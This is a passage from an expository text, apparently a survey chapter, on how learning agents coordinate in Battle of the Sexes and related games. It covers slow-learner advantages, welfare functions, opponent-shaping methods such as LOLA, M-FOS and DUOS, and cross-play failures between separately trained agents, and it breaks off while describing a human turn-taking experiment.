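If both players shift a little towards Bach, each shift reinforces the other and both grow. If they shift in opposite directions, each shift counteracts the other, and in the right proportions both die away. The two rates of growth are +(70/17)√(*ab*) and −(70/17)√(*ab*). The resting point is therefore a saddle, which attracts along one direction and repels along another. Almost any small disturbance will eventually carry the learners away from it, towards one concert or the other.

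When the players learn at the same speed, every pair that starts above the line *x* + *y* = 1 ends at Bach, and every pair that starts below it ends at Stravinsky. On the line, *y* equals 1 − *x*, and substituting this into the equations gives *y*′ = −*x*′. The sum therefore stays at 1, and the pair moves along the line to the mixed equilibrium. Paths in this model cannot cross, so a pair that starts above the line stays above it. The region where both players turn away from Bach lies entirely below the line, so a pair above the line is either already in the region where both lean far enough towards Bach to encourage each other, or moves into it.

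### Why the slower learner gets its favourite

Suppose both players start by insisting on their own preference, with *x* = 0.9 and *y* = 0.1. They meet in only 18% of rounds and earn 1.53 each on average, so both learn to give way: *x* falls and *y* rises. The outcome depends on who reaches a tipping point first. If *y* passes 7/17 while *x* is still above 10/17, player 1 has reason to return to Bach and player 2 has reason to keep moving toward it.

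The equations show exactly who wins this race. Dividing one by the other and integrating gives a quantity that stays constant throughout learning:

*b*·D(*x*) − *a*·D(1 − *y*), where D(*z*) = 10 ln(10/(17*z*)) + 7 ln(7/(17(1 − *z*))).

D is zero when *z* = 10/17 and positive everywhere else.

1. At the start, *x* and 1 − *y* are both 0.9. D(0.9) is about 5.65, so the constant is 5.65(*b* − *a*).
2. If player 2 learns faster, *b* is greater than *a* and the constant is positive.
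3. D(*x*) can then never reach zero, which means that *x* never falls as far as 10/17.
4. Player 2 therefore keeps moving towards Bach. Once *y* passes 7/17, player 1 does too.

If player 1 learns faster, both players end up choosing Stravinsky, by the same argument. The size of the difference in speed affects only how much the slower learner concedes before they get there.

| Player 2's learning speed | Player 1's lowest chance of choosing Bach | Where they end |
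|---|---|---|
| Same as player 1's | 59% | Mixed equilibrium |
| 10% faster | 70% | Bach |
| Twice as fast | 83% | Bach |
| Ten times as fast | 89% | Bach |

The first row depends on an exact balance between the learners. With real learners, chance variation in results would soon push an evenly matched pair to one side of the line or the other.

Biologists call a similar result the Red King effect. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King Effect*, studied how two species that benefit from each other divide the gains, and found that the more slowly evolving species is likely to get the larger share. They explain that slow evolution "ties the hands" of a species, which makes its threats credible. The name plays on the Red Queen hypothesis, which holds that fast evolution is an advantage.

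A player's stake in the game can have the same effect as its speed. Doubling all of player 2's payoffs changes the equations exactly as doubling *b* does, so the player with more to lose from failing to coordinate gives way sooner. *The Evolution of Scientific Credit* (2025) gives an example in its model of how researchers settle the order of authors on a paper. Senior researchers who contribute more also lose more when a collaboration fails, so they adapt faster and come to accept a convention that can deny them first authorship.

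However, a slow learner can still lose if it starts in a weak position. With *x* = 0.8 and *y* = 0.1, player 1 gets Bach only if player 2 learns more than about 2.9 times as fast. The faster learner has the advantage if both players start by yielding, say with *x* = 0.1 and *y* = 0.9, because each then moves back towards its own favourite and the faster one gets there first. The slow learner's advantage may not extend to larger groups either. Gokhale and Traulsen (2013) found in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* that interactions among several individuals can favour faster evolution even where slower evolution wins between two.

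### When it pays not to learn

An agent that never changes its behaviour is the extreme case of a slow learner. If player 1 always chooses Bach, then *x* = 1 and player 2's equation becomes *y*′ = 7*b*·*y*(1 − *y*). This is positive whenever *y* is between 0 and 1, so player 2 always ends up at Bach. Player 1's behaviour serves as the early announcement that Luce and Raiffa described.

Two agents of this kind never choose the same concert, because neither adapts to the other. A designer choosing between a fixed agent and a learner therefore faces another game. The table gives average payoffs per round after any learning has ended, assuming that two learners are equally likely to settle on either concert.

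| | Player 2 learns | Player 2 always insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 learns** | 8.5, 8.5 | 7, 10 |
| **Player 1 always insists** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of Chicken. Insisting is better against a learner but worse against another agent that insists, so a designer needs some idea of what the other designer will do to make the right choice. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* reports much the same pattern for the snowdrift game, which has the same order of payoffs as Chicken. In those simulations, the learner less sensitive to payoffs earned more, and each player did best to be sensitive when the other was not.

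Designers can also adjust the learning rate instead of switching learning off. Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026), in *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, study firms that set the learning rates of their pricing programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program gradually learns to undercut its rival, and in some markets a fast learner makes the rival cut its prices sooner. In one example, with the rival's learning rate fixed at 1, a firm earned the most with a rate of about 0.91. The researchers add that in coordination games, which they are still studying, choosing the rates becomes a problem of equilibrium selection. Designers would then face the same problem in choosing rates that their programs face in choosing actions.

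An agent also loses reward while it waits for a partner to adapt. *Stackelberg POMDP* (2022) examines an agent that trains to lead a Q-learning follower in a variant of Battle of the Sexes. The follower receives a reward of only 0.001 at the leader's preferred outcome, so it is slow to adapt. If the leader's training counts the rewards it misses during that time, it may not learn the commitment that would eventually give it the highest reward. Whether an agent benefits from insisting on its preferred outcome therefore depends on how long the game lasts as well as on the partner.

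### Exploration and starting values

The model so far assumes that players stop exploring. Kianercy and Galstyan's exploration term keeps both actions in use, and if it is strong enough, the two destinations disappear. In the running example, their equations give a critical temperature (the strength of exploration) of about 4.2. At a temperature of 3, when a pair settles near Bach, one player chooses it 93% of the time and the other 88%, and there is a mirror-image outcome near Stravinsky. Above 4.2, the only resting point is close to even odds for both players, and they meet about half the time wherever they started.

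Kianercy and Galstyan find that in most coordination games, strong exploration leaves the players near the equilibrium that is safer when the partner is unpredictable. In Battle of the Sexes, neither equilibrium is safer for both players, because each does better against a random partner by choosing its own favourite. Exploration therefore weakens coordination without favouring either equilibrium.

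Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration behaves a little differently, because the agent switches abruptly when one estimate overtakes the other. Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010), in *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration*, analyse an idealised version with extremely small learning steps. They prove that two such learners settle on one of the two pure equilibria in Battle of the Sexes, generally assuming that all Q-values start at the highest value the payoffs allow. When the players' favoured actions don't match, their estimates of those actions fall until one player switches. Once the actions match, neither player gains by switching.

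This argument assumes that one player switches before the other. Two identical learners could switch at the same time and keep failing to coordinate, much as Arifovic and Ledyard's "inspired" agents did when both tried to take turns in the same order. Random exploration would normally make them switch at different times. Wunder and colleagues find that in Chicken, some starting values lead to endless cycles instead, because mutual yielding has a high enough payoff to attract the learners but isn't an equilibrium.

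Goll and colleagues raise a more general problem with replicator dynamics, which model the agent as updating both Q-values at every step. Ordinary Q-learning updates only the value of the chosen action, so an agent that rarely tries an action can keep an outdated estimate of it for a long time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this difference produced long periods of cooperation that later broke down, a pattern the simpler replicator equations do not reproduce. Goll and colleagues did not test Battle of the Sexes, but the exact tipping points and dividing line above come from the averaged model, and an ordinary Q-learner need not follow them closely.

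### Fixed and learning agents in simulation

*Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* puts fixed and learning agents together in a game that pays the two players 3 and 2 for meeting at one venue, 2 and 3 for meeting at the other, and nothing if they don't meet. Two of its three agent types draw on prospect theory, in which people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and give too much weight to small probabilities.

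- The **AI agent** is a Q-learner that tries to maximise its average reward.
- The **learning human** is also a Q-learner, but it applies prospect theory to its estimates before choosing. Losses count 2.25 times as much as gains. Its reference point comes from its own recent payoffs, its partner's recent payoffs or its own value estimates.
- The **aware human** knows the payoff table and does not learn. For each of its two options, it works out its partner's best reply, and then it picks the option that gives the better result by its own prospect-theory values.

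Despite the names, all three are programs. The aware human always insists, because it expects its partner to follow wherever it goes and prefers 3 to 2. This is the stubborn agent mentioned earlier, and two of them never meet because each expects the other to follow. (The paper records this result as (0, 1), which under its definition of the two probabilities would mean that both yielded, but its algorithm and discussion show that both insisted.)

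This agent responds to the reply it imagines rather than to what its partner does, although the paper describes it as playing a best response. If the partner keeps going to the other venue, the best response is to join them. Any agent that preferred a payoff of 3 to one of 2 and expected to be followed would make the same choice, so prospect theory isn't needed to explain the failure. The same reasoning led two aware humans to crash in the paper's version of Chicken.

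The learning agents trained for 50,000 rounds, in 500 blocks of 100, with a learning rate of 0.01. At first they chose at random 30% of the time. This share shrank by 0.5% of its value after each block, so it would end at about 2.4%, above the set minimum of 1%. The researchers compared behaviour over the last 5,000 rounds.

Learners with no memory of earlier rounds gave way to the aware human, as the replicator model predicts, and most pairs of learners settled on one venue. The exception was the learning human whose reference point was based on its own or its partner's recent payoffs. Against another learner, it went to its partner's favourite venue about 90% of the time and its own about 10%, even though the partner always went to the partner's favourite. Both lost about a tenth of their payoffs as a result, and random exploration was too rare to explain the mismatches. The researchers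 attribute them to the agent's two estimates both being far above its reference point, where prospect theory makes the difference between them seem small.

In a second set of simulations, the learners could base their choices on the previous two rounds. Memory allows a learner to follow a rule such as "go to the venue we did not visit last time", though it may not learn to do so. A learner without memory cannot follow such a rule because it has only one probability of choosing each venue. The aware human ignored the extra information and kept insisting.

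Some learners stopped settling on one venue. With either kind of reference point based on recent payoffs, a learning human as player 1 and an AI agent as player 2 each chose the two venues about equally often. When they swapped roles, they settled on a single venue again. The game is symmetric, so the difference must come from something other than the payoffs, such as starting values, how the program breaks ties, or chance.

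Two agents can split their visits equally between the venues without taking turns. A pair that alternated perfectly would meet every round and average 2.5 each per round. If each agent instead tossed its own coin, both would still visit each venue half the time, but they would meet in only half of the rounds and average 1.25 each.

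## Agents trained separately on different ideas of fairness

Two simple learners that train together usually end up choosing the same concert. Agents that train separately have no shared history on which to base that choice, and each may have learned a different idea of a fair result. Stastny and colleagues studied this problem by imagining two companies that each train a system to negotiate for them and then deploy it without consulting the other.

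*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a working draft of March 2021 by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, compares separately trained agents to a buyer in an example by the economist Thomas Schelling. The buyer's board authorises its agent to pay at most $16,000 for a house, and cannot meet again for months. If the seller knows this, the buyer gets that price. But if the seller is already committed to $19,000, there is no sale. Training can commit an agent in a similar way, because it fixes how the agent balances its own side's interests against the other's.

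### Three standards and three answers

The experiments use a version of Battle of the Sexes with asymmetric payoffs.

| | Player 2: Bach | Player 2: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both players still want to meet, but player 1 prefers Bach by two points, while player 2 prefers Stravinsky by only one. The table below scores three ways of meeting by three common welfare functions: the sum of the payoffs, the smaller payoff and the product.

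| Pattern | Payoffs | Sum | Smaller payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Bach | 4, 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| Always Stravinsky | 2, 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| Half and half | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |

The sum of the payoffs is highest when the players always meet at Bach, and the smaller payoff is highest when they always meet at Stravinsky. The product is highest with an even mixture of the two, which the players can reach by alternating or by tossing a shared coin. If *p* is the share of meetings at Bach, the average payoffs are 2 + 2*p* and 2 − *p*, and their product, 4 + 2*p* − 2*p*², is highest at *p* = ½. A fourth rule, named after Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, gives each player the same fraction of the most they could get. Under this rule, the players also use the even mixture, and each receives 75% of their maximum.

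Maximising the sum gives the most total value, and maximising the smaller payoff protects whoever does worse. However, both rules treat a point as worth the same to each player. Multiplying all of player 2's payoffs by five would not change player 2's preferences, but the payoffs would become (4, 5) for Bach and (2, 10) for Stravinsky. The sum would now select Stravinsky, and the smaller payoff would select Bach. The product would still select the even mixture, but it can leave a player worse off when the available payoffs increase. None of the four rules has all five properties that Stastny and colleagues list as desirable in a welfare function.

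In the symmetric game, with payoffs of 10 and 7, these rules do not conflict. Every mixture of the two concerts has a sum of 17, and the even mixture maximises both the smaller payoff and the product. An impartial rule gives an outcome the same score when the players exchange payoffs, so (10, 7) and (7, 10) score equally, and the midpoint is the obvious compromise. In the asymmetric game, exchanging the payoffs at Bach turns (4, 1) into (1, 4), which the players cannot reach. Choosing a fair outcome therefore requires weighing two points for player 1 against one for player 2, and impartiality alone doesn't determine how.

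Impartiality excludes some outcomes. Suppose the two concerts gave the players payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). An impartial rule would score (1, 11) the same as (11, 1), which is worse for both players than (15, 10). Player 2 might still hold out for the 11, but could not defend that choice by any impartial standard. In the difficult cases, each side can defend its choice. Stastny and colleagues use the term "normative disagreement" for the result when agents have trained on incompatible welfare functions.

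### Learning that allows for the partner's learning

The researchers tested two methods that had already produced cooperation in other games. One was LOLA, introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017). An ordinary "naive" learner treats its partner as fixed. A LOLA learner assumes that its partner is a naive learner about to take one learning step, and accounts for how its own policy will affect that step. LOLA was the first of a family of methods, called opponent shaping, that account for this kind of influence.

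Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable numbers that define the two policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be the players' expected rewards. Player 1 updates its policy as follows:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

Here ∇₁ and ∇₂ are rates of change with respect to θ₁ and θ₂, δ is player 1's step size, and η is the step size player 1 assumes for its partner. The first added term is ordinary learning, which moves θ₁ in the direction that raises player 1's reward. The second multiplies how much player 1 would gain from a change in its partner's policy by how much a change in player 1's policy would alter the partner's next step.

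A single round of the asymmetric game shows the effect. Let *x* and *y* be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 choose Bach, and treat these as the numbers that the learners adjust. Player 1's update is then

*x* ← *x* + δ[(6*y* − 2) + 3η(6*x* − 2)].

Suppose *x* is 0.5, *y* is 0.2 and η is 0.5. The ordinary part is −0.8, so a naive learner would move towards Stravinsky, which player 2 usually chooses. The LOLA part is +1.5, so a LOLA learner moves towards Bach instead. It gives up some reward now because a higher *x* will make Bach more rewarding for player 2. This works well if player 2 is a naive learner, but if player 2 also uses LOLA, its own extra term pushes it towards Stravinsky. Each learner then moves towards its favourite because its update assumes that the other will follow.

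LOLA became known for its results in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In 50 training runs by Foerster and colleagues, naive learners ended up defecting against each other. Pairs of LOLA learners instead arrived at tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move.

### Forty runs of the asymmetric game

In the draft, Stastny and colleagues trained 40 pairs of LOLA agents on the repeated asymmetric game. Each agent's choice could depend on what both players had done in the previous round. The researchers then tested the agents with their training partners (self-play) and in 40 randomly chosen pairs from different runs (cross-play).

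| LOLA agents | Player 1's average | Player 2's average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 2.69 | 1.34 | 4.03 |
| Cross-play | 1.30 | 0.70 | 2.00 |

Pairing agents from different training runs halved their combined score. Since players earn points only by meeting, the average scores can be used to work out how often they met, which was in about 90% of rounds with their training partners but only 45% with agents from other runs. The scores with new partners are almost exactly those of the game's mixed equilibrium, which gives 1.33 to player 1 and 0.67 to player 2, with meetings in 44% of rounds. The agents were not necessarily randomising, because the same average could result if some pairs always met and others never did. On average, though, their training gave them no advantage over the mixed equilibrium once they changed partners.

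This happened because different self-play runs had settled on different standards by accident. Most pairs ended up near one of three patterns: always Bach, always Stravinsky, or alternating between them. The three welfare functions select these same patterns, but LOLA has no welfare function, and each agent was learning only to increase its own reward. The draft suggests that punishment made matters worse. If the agents had learned to punish any departure from their own pattern, as tit-for-tat does, two agents with different patterns would punish each other.

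LOLA's scores are now mainly of historical interest, since the method dates from 2017 and has many successors. However, the results for the other method show that the problem these scores illustrate is not specific to LOLA.

### Agents that cooperate by a chosen standard

In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) extended tit-for-tat to games where no single action amounts to "cooperate" or "defect". They called their method approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT).

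1. **Training.** The agent learns a cooperative policy, which maximises the sum of both players' rewards, and a policy to use as punishment.
2. **Keeping account.** During play, the agent estimates how much its partner gains from each action, compared with the action that the cooperative policy recommends. It adds these gains to a running total.
3. **Punishing.** If the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the punishing policy for long enough to cost its partner more than the partner gained.
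4. **Returning.** The agent then goes back to cooperating.

The design assumes that everyone agrees on what cooperation is. Lerer and Peysakhovich acknowledged this and warned that players who can split the gains in several ways face a coordination problem as well as a cooperation problem. They did not solve the coordination problem, but noted that a designer could replace the sum of payoffs with another objective.

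Stastny and colleagues' version, amTFT(*w*), trains its cooperative policy on any welfare function *w* and its punishing policy to minimise the partner's reward. They used two welfare functions, the sum of the players' rewards and that sum minus a penalty for unequal rewards. The penalty depends on a running average of each player's recent rewards. In a simplified version that subtracts β times the difference between the two payoffs in a single round, Bach would score 5 − 3β and Stravinsky would score 4, so any β above ⅓ would select Stravinsky. They say they chose these two functions largely because standard learning methods can maximise them, not because they are especially good accounts of fairness.

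The draft again reports averages over 40 training runs.

| Welfare functions | Partner | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the sum | From the same run | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Both use the sum | From another run | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both penalise inequality | From the same run | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Both penalise inequality | From another run | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One of each | From another run | 0.00 | 0.00 |

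Agents with the same welfare function did almost as well with an unfamiliar partner as with the one they had trained with. Agents with different welfare functions always went to different concerts and got nothing. When player 1 used the sum of payoffs and player 2 penalised inequality, each went to their own favourite concert. When they swapped welfare functions, each went to the other's favourite, because player 1 was now willing to accept equal payoffs and player 2 was willing to take the smaller share.

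Punishment did not cause these failures. Suppose player 1 goes to Bach and expects player 2 there, but player 2 goes to Stravinsky. Player 2 gets 0 instead of 1, so its gain from the unexpected action is −1 and the running total does not rise. Player 1 therefore does not treat this as defection, and it has no other way to respond, so it keeps going to Bach.

The near-perfect scores for agents with the same welfare function exclude some agents that learned the wrong goal. Stastny and colleagues report that, in the asymmetric game, some agents meant to maximise the sum learned to meet at Stravinsky instead, and were discarded. In practice, two companies could agree to maximise the sum and still deploy agents that go to different concerts, because one agent had not learned what its designers intended.

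### The contrast with the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the draft's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. All four welfare functions select mutual cooperation because it has the highest total payoff and the highest minimum payoff, and it gives both players the same gain over mutual defection. Two designers with different views of fairness would therefore train their agents towards the same outcome.

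When Stastny and colleagues paired LOLA agents from different training runs in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, every pair cooperated. These agents had the same learning method and kind of memory as those that failed in the asymmetric concert game. Testing the method only in the Prisoner's Dilemma, or only in self-play, would not have revealed this failure.

The researchers wanted a game that combined a temptation to defect with a choice between several good outcomes, so they adapted the Coin Game, in which a red player and a blue player collect coins on a grid. In the original, a player earns 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The obvious way to cooperate is for each player to collect only coins of their own colour.

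The asymmetric version places two coins on the grid at a time. Both players must move onto a "cooperation coin" together to collect it, and it benefits one of them more than the other. Only the player of the matching colour can collect a "disagreement coin". The pair earns the highest total by always taking the cooperation coin. A rule that takes inequality into account allows the player who benefits less to sometimes take a disagreement coin instead.

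This creates an ambiguity that the concert game lacks. A player who breaks off to collect a disagreement coin may be cheating or following a reasonable rule for equalising rewards. The amTFT agents sometimes treated such moves as defection and punished them.

To compare games with different payoffs, the researchers scored each pair by the welfare function that rated it most favourably. A score of 1 means the pair did as well as possible by at least one of the two welfare functions, and 0 means it did no better than if cooperation had failed. Two separately trained agents that both maximised the sum of their payoffs scored 0.82, and two that both penalised inequality scored 0.95. A pair with one of each scored 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 when the players swapped welfare functions.

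The difference between 0.12 and 0.92 probably depends on which player benefits more from the cooperation coin. If that player maximises the sum of the rewards, it will treat its partner's attempts to equalise them as defection. If that player penalises inequality, it will tolerate such attempts, but its sum-maximising partner will not make any. Stastny and colleagues did not test this explanation. It would mean that normative disagreement does serious damage only when one player demands more than the other will concede, whereas in the concert game it did just as much damage when both players gave way.

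The evidence from LOLA is weaker in this game. Most of its runs learned fairly equal outcomes, and the researchers labelled the runs that came slightly closer to the highest total as following the sum. Pairs of agents with different labels did not do much worse than pairs with the same label. The researchers also discarded runs in which neither agent learned to collect any coins.

### Agents that can change their standard

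An agent that follows one welfare function cannot respond sensibly to a partner that follows another. Stastny and colleagues therefore gave their agent a list of acceptable welfare functions that it can switch between. They call such an agent norm-adaptive. Their version, amTFT(*W*), works in three steps.

1. The agent starts by following one welfare function from its list, which it can choose at random or by preference.
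2. If its partner's behaviour fits a different welfare function, the agent draws again from its own list.
3. If its partner's behaviour looks like defection, the agent punishes it as before.

Checking for disagreement first stops the agent from punishing a partner who merely has a different idea of fairness. In the asymmetric concert game, coordination failed only when the two lists had nothing in common. The table gives the scores for the asymmetric Coin Game, again with separately trained agents.

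| | Partner uses the sum | Partner penalises inequality | Partner accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent uses the sum** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Agent penalises inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Agent accepts either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The worst combination improves from 0.12 to 0.69 if only the partner is flexible, and to 0.91 if only the agent is. One flexible player is enough to avoid most of the loss. However, the flexible agents choose between two standards that their designers wrote down in advance, and every agent in the experiment used one or both of them. In the real world, an agent could meet a partner whose idea of fairness is not on its list, and might well mistake disagreement for defection.

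### Why flexibility invites exploitation

A flexible agent coordinates more often but gets its preferred standard less often. If it accepts either standard and its partner accepts only one, the pair uses the partner's. The draft illustrates this with agents that announce lists of the welfare functions they accept before playing the asymmetric concert game. A random draw picks one of the functions on both lists, or each agent follows its own default if the lists don't overlap. The following payoffs, which Stastny and colleagues measured, are for the case in which each player either insists on the standard that favours them or accepts both.

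| | Player 2 accepts both | Player 2 accepts only the inequality rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 accepts both** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 accepts only the sum** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If both players accept both standards, they get 3 and 1.5. But player 1 could then get 4 by refusing the inequality rule, and player 2 could get 2 by refusing the sum rule. If both refuse, they get nothing. This is a game of Chicken, as is the designer's choice between an agent that learns and one that never changes. Letting agents accept several norms has moved the conflict from which concert to attend to which norms to accept.

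The draft compares this with pure coordination, where announcing that one accepts both concerts can never lead to a worse result than announcing only one. Flexibility is a disadvantage only when the players want different things.

The random draw does not remove the disagreement either, because the players could dispute its odds. Player 1 would like the sum to come up more often, and player 2 would like it to come up less often. Agents that switch standards during play have the same problem. An agent can draw its preferred welfare function more often than the other one, but it then takes longer to reach agreement with a partner who has the opposite bias.

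Stastny and colleagues argue that no design can entirely avoid this tradeoff. Their reasoning is clearest when each player insists on the standard that favours them.

1. Suppose player 1's policy supports always meeting at Bach as an equilibrium. Player 2 gets 1 there and must have no better response to player 1's policy.
2. Player 2 therefore cannot get more than 1 against that policy by holding out for Stravinsky. If it could, it would have a reason to hold out.
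3. Suppose player 2's policy likewise supports always meeting at Stravinsky. Player 1 gets 2 there, so it cannot get more than 2 against that policy by holding out for Bach.

When the players use these two policies, player 1 gets at most 2 and player 2 at most 1, which is what each would have received by accepting the other's standard. Their combined payoff is at most 3, compared with 4 or 5 if they had agreed. A policy that gives more than this to players who disagree also gives them a reason to disagree.

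Actual results can be much lower than this limit. Stastny and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, two policies that are each optimal by their own standard can still punish each other indefinitely. Better design can therefore recover some of the loss, for example by making an agent fall back on a shared procedure instead of retaliating. But an agent that exceeds the limit against partners with other standards must give up some of its protection against exploitation.

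Flexibility can still be a good choice. In Chicken, accepting both standards gives a player a higher expected payoff if the other player is likely to insist on one. The draft also suggests that accepting both can be reasonable because it avoids the outcome both players like least, even though it isn't an equilibrium for both to do so.

### What later methods changed

*COLA* (2022) calls LOLA's tendency to push towards its own favourite "arrogant", because a LOLA agent assumes that it can shape its partner without having to adapt to being shaped in return. *The Danger Of Arrogance* (Levi, Lu and colleagues, 2024) shows that LOLA and several later methods approximate a Stackelberg strategy, the best choice for a player whose partner will see that choice and then respond in their own interest. In Battle of the Sexes, that means insisting on one's own favourite, so two players who both do this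 get nothing.

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) tested learning agents in a version of Chicken in which each driver scores −100 in a crash and between −1 and 1 otherwise. Two LOLA learners playing each other averaged −85.96. The paper's own method, M-FOS, treats each stretch of play as one move in a longer game and learns by trial and error which policy to use next. It doesn't need to know how its partner learns, so it can plan over many of the partner's learning steps. M-FOS averaged 0.97 against a naive learner, which averaged −1.03.

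Two M-FOS agents averaged −0.01, close to the 0 that each gets when both swerve. This required a training schedule in which each agent started with naive partners and gradually met more agents of its own kind. The researchers scored the agents with the same partners they had trained with, so the result shows that two shapers can learn to get along, but not that separately trained shapers would.

Levi and colleagues tried to correct arrogance by changing what the shaping agent maximises. If both players in Chicken maximise the smaller of their two payoffs, they avoid disaster. This fails in the symmetric Battle of the Sexes because the smaller payoff is the same at both concerts, so the players have no way to choose between them. Minimising the difference in payoffs selects a single solution, the mixed equilibrium, which is fair but leaves the players often failing to meet.

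Levi and colleagues found that no single welfare function worked in every game they examined, so they let the agent learn which one to use. Their method, WelFuSe, tries different welfare functions over many episodes and favours those that have brought the agent the most reward. In Chicken, it learned to pursue its own reward against a naive learner and to use a mixture of the two fairness rules against another WelFuSe agent. This is a learned counterpart of the norm-adaptive agent's switching. But the two WelFuSe agents adapted to each other over repeated episodes, which agents that meet only once could not do.

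Other methods improved shaping in more complicated games. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) introduced Shaper, which replaces the two parts of M-FOS with one network that remembers earlier episodes. In a grid-world Prisoner's Dilemma, Shaper scored 22.4 points per episode against a naive learner, which scored 21.5, while two naive learners trained together scored about 5.6 each. Khan and colleagues also found that simple strategies could shape a partner in the Coin Game, so the game is a weaker test of these methods than researchers had assumed.

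Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a simpler way to express what the shaping methods have in common. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average result in the same situation. Their method replaces player 1's advantage at time *t* with

A₁(*t*) + βγ · [past sum of A₁] · A₂(*t*),

where β sets the strength of the shaping, γ discounts distant rewards and the past sum gives less weight to older results. If the interaction has gone well for player 1 so far, the added term favours actions that help player 2. If it has gone badly, the term favours actions that hurt player 2. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this produced something close to tit-for-tat.

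Duque and colleagues froze their trained agents and tested them against partners they had not trained with. In the Coin Game, the agents cooperated with an unconditional cooperator and avoided exploitation by an unconditional defector. This is a stronger test than self-play, but the Coin Game has one obvious way to cooperate. The paper also proves that the method keeps players at a Nash equilibrium once they reach it, so in Battle of the Sexes it would not reconcile pairs that had settled on different concerts.

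Researchers have since applied these ideas to language models. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) trains a language model to shape a naive partner, then tests each pair over 100 games, which is self-play in the sense used here. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses Advantage Alignment to train models that cooperate without being easy to exploit.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the broadest recent comparison in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, running tournaments between different methods in five games. The games included Chicken and the Stag Hunt but not Battle of the Sexes. Together, Chicken and the Stag Hunt show how much depends on whether the players want the same outcome. In Chicken, the drivers got 3 each if both swerved and 0 each if they crashed. If only one swerved, that driver got 1 and the other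 got 4. In the Stag Hunt, players who caught the stag together got 4 each.

| Pair | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| M-FOS and Shaper | 0.06, 0.26 | 3.97, 3.97 |
| M-FOS and a naive learner | 3.91, 0.98 | 3.93, 3.94 |
| Shaper and a naive learner | 3.92, 0.98 | 3.82, 3.85 |

When paired with each other, M-FOS and Shaper coordinated almost perfectly on the stag in Stag Hunt but crashed almost every time in Chicken. Each also scored very low in Chicken against copies of itself. Lee and colleagues suggest that the two methods learned mainly to exploit because they trained only with naive learners. The naive learner's average score against all its opponents in Chicken ranked second of seven, ahead of both. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation paid 3 each, the two shapers earned only 1.42 and 1.35 against each other. The success of separately trained LOLA agents in that game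 therefore does not extend to every later method.

Lee and colleagues' method, DUOS, did much better when its agents played each other. An agent learns a rule for changing its policy after each match, using only its own experience. In Chicken, DUOS agents averaged 2.92 in tests that included pairs from different training runs, although they had trained only on the Prisoner's Dilemma. Of these methods, DUOS comes closest to passing a cross-play test in a game with conflicting equilibria.

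Two features of the test limit what it implies for the concert game. First, yielding is safe in Chicken but not in Battle of the Sexes. Second, when DUOS trains against a copy of itself, both copies receive credit for the average of their rewards, so all DUOS agents share a welfare function equivalent to the sum of rewards. That function would favour Bach in the asymmetric concert game, but a partner whose designers preferred equal payoffs would still go to Stravinsky, and the two would not meet.

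## Turn-taking when agents must avoid each other

In Battle of the Exes, two players must make different choices, and one choice has a higher payoff. *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments* (Hawkins and Goldstone, 2016) introduced the game with a story about a separated couple who take their coffee break at the same time. Their town has two coffee shops, one with better coffee. If the exes go to different shops, both enjoy the break, though one gets better coffee. If they run into each other, neither enjoys it. The game looks like this with the payoffs of the running example.

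| | Player 2: better shop | Player 2: other shop |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: better shop** | 0, 0 | 10, 7 |
| **Player 1: other shop** | 7, 10 | 0, 0 |

If going to the better shop counts as insisting and going to the other as yielding, these are exactly the payoffs of Battle of the Sexes, so the equilibria are the same.

The new story does change what players can use to coordinate. A pair in Battle of the Sexes can settle on a place, but the exes both prefer the same place and have to decide who gets it. They could take turns. Hawkins and Goldstone describe another solution for when the coffee comes from two carts that are randomly assigned to two street corners each day. If each ex sticks to a different corner, they never meet, and the random placement gives each the better coffee half the time in the long run, just as a coin flip that both could see would.

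### Giving way in mid-round

Hawkins and Goldstone recruited 284 pairs through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Their main tests used only 223 of these pairs because some players dropped out or stopped paying attention. Each player steered a triangle across a screen towards one of two targets. One target was worth 1 cent. The other was worth 2 cents for some pairs and 4 cents for others. One target was at the top and the other at the bottom, in random order each round.

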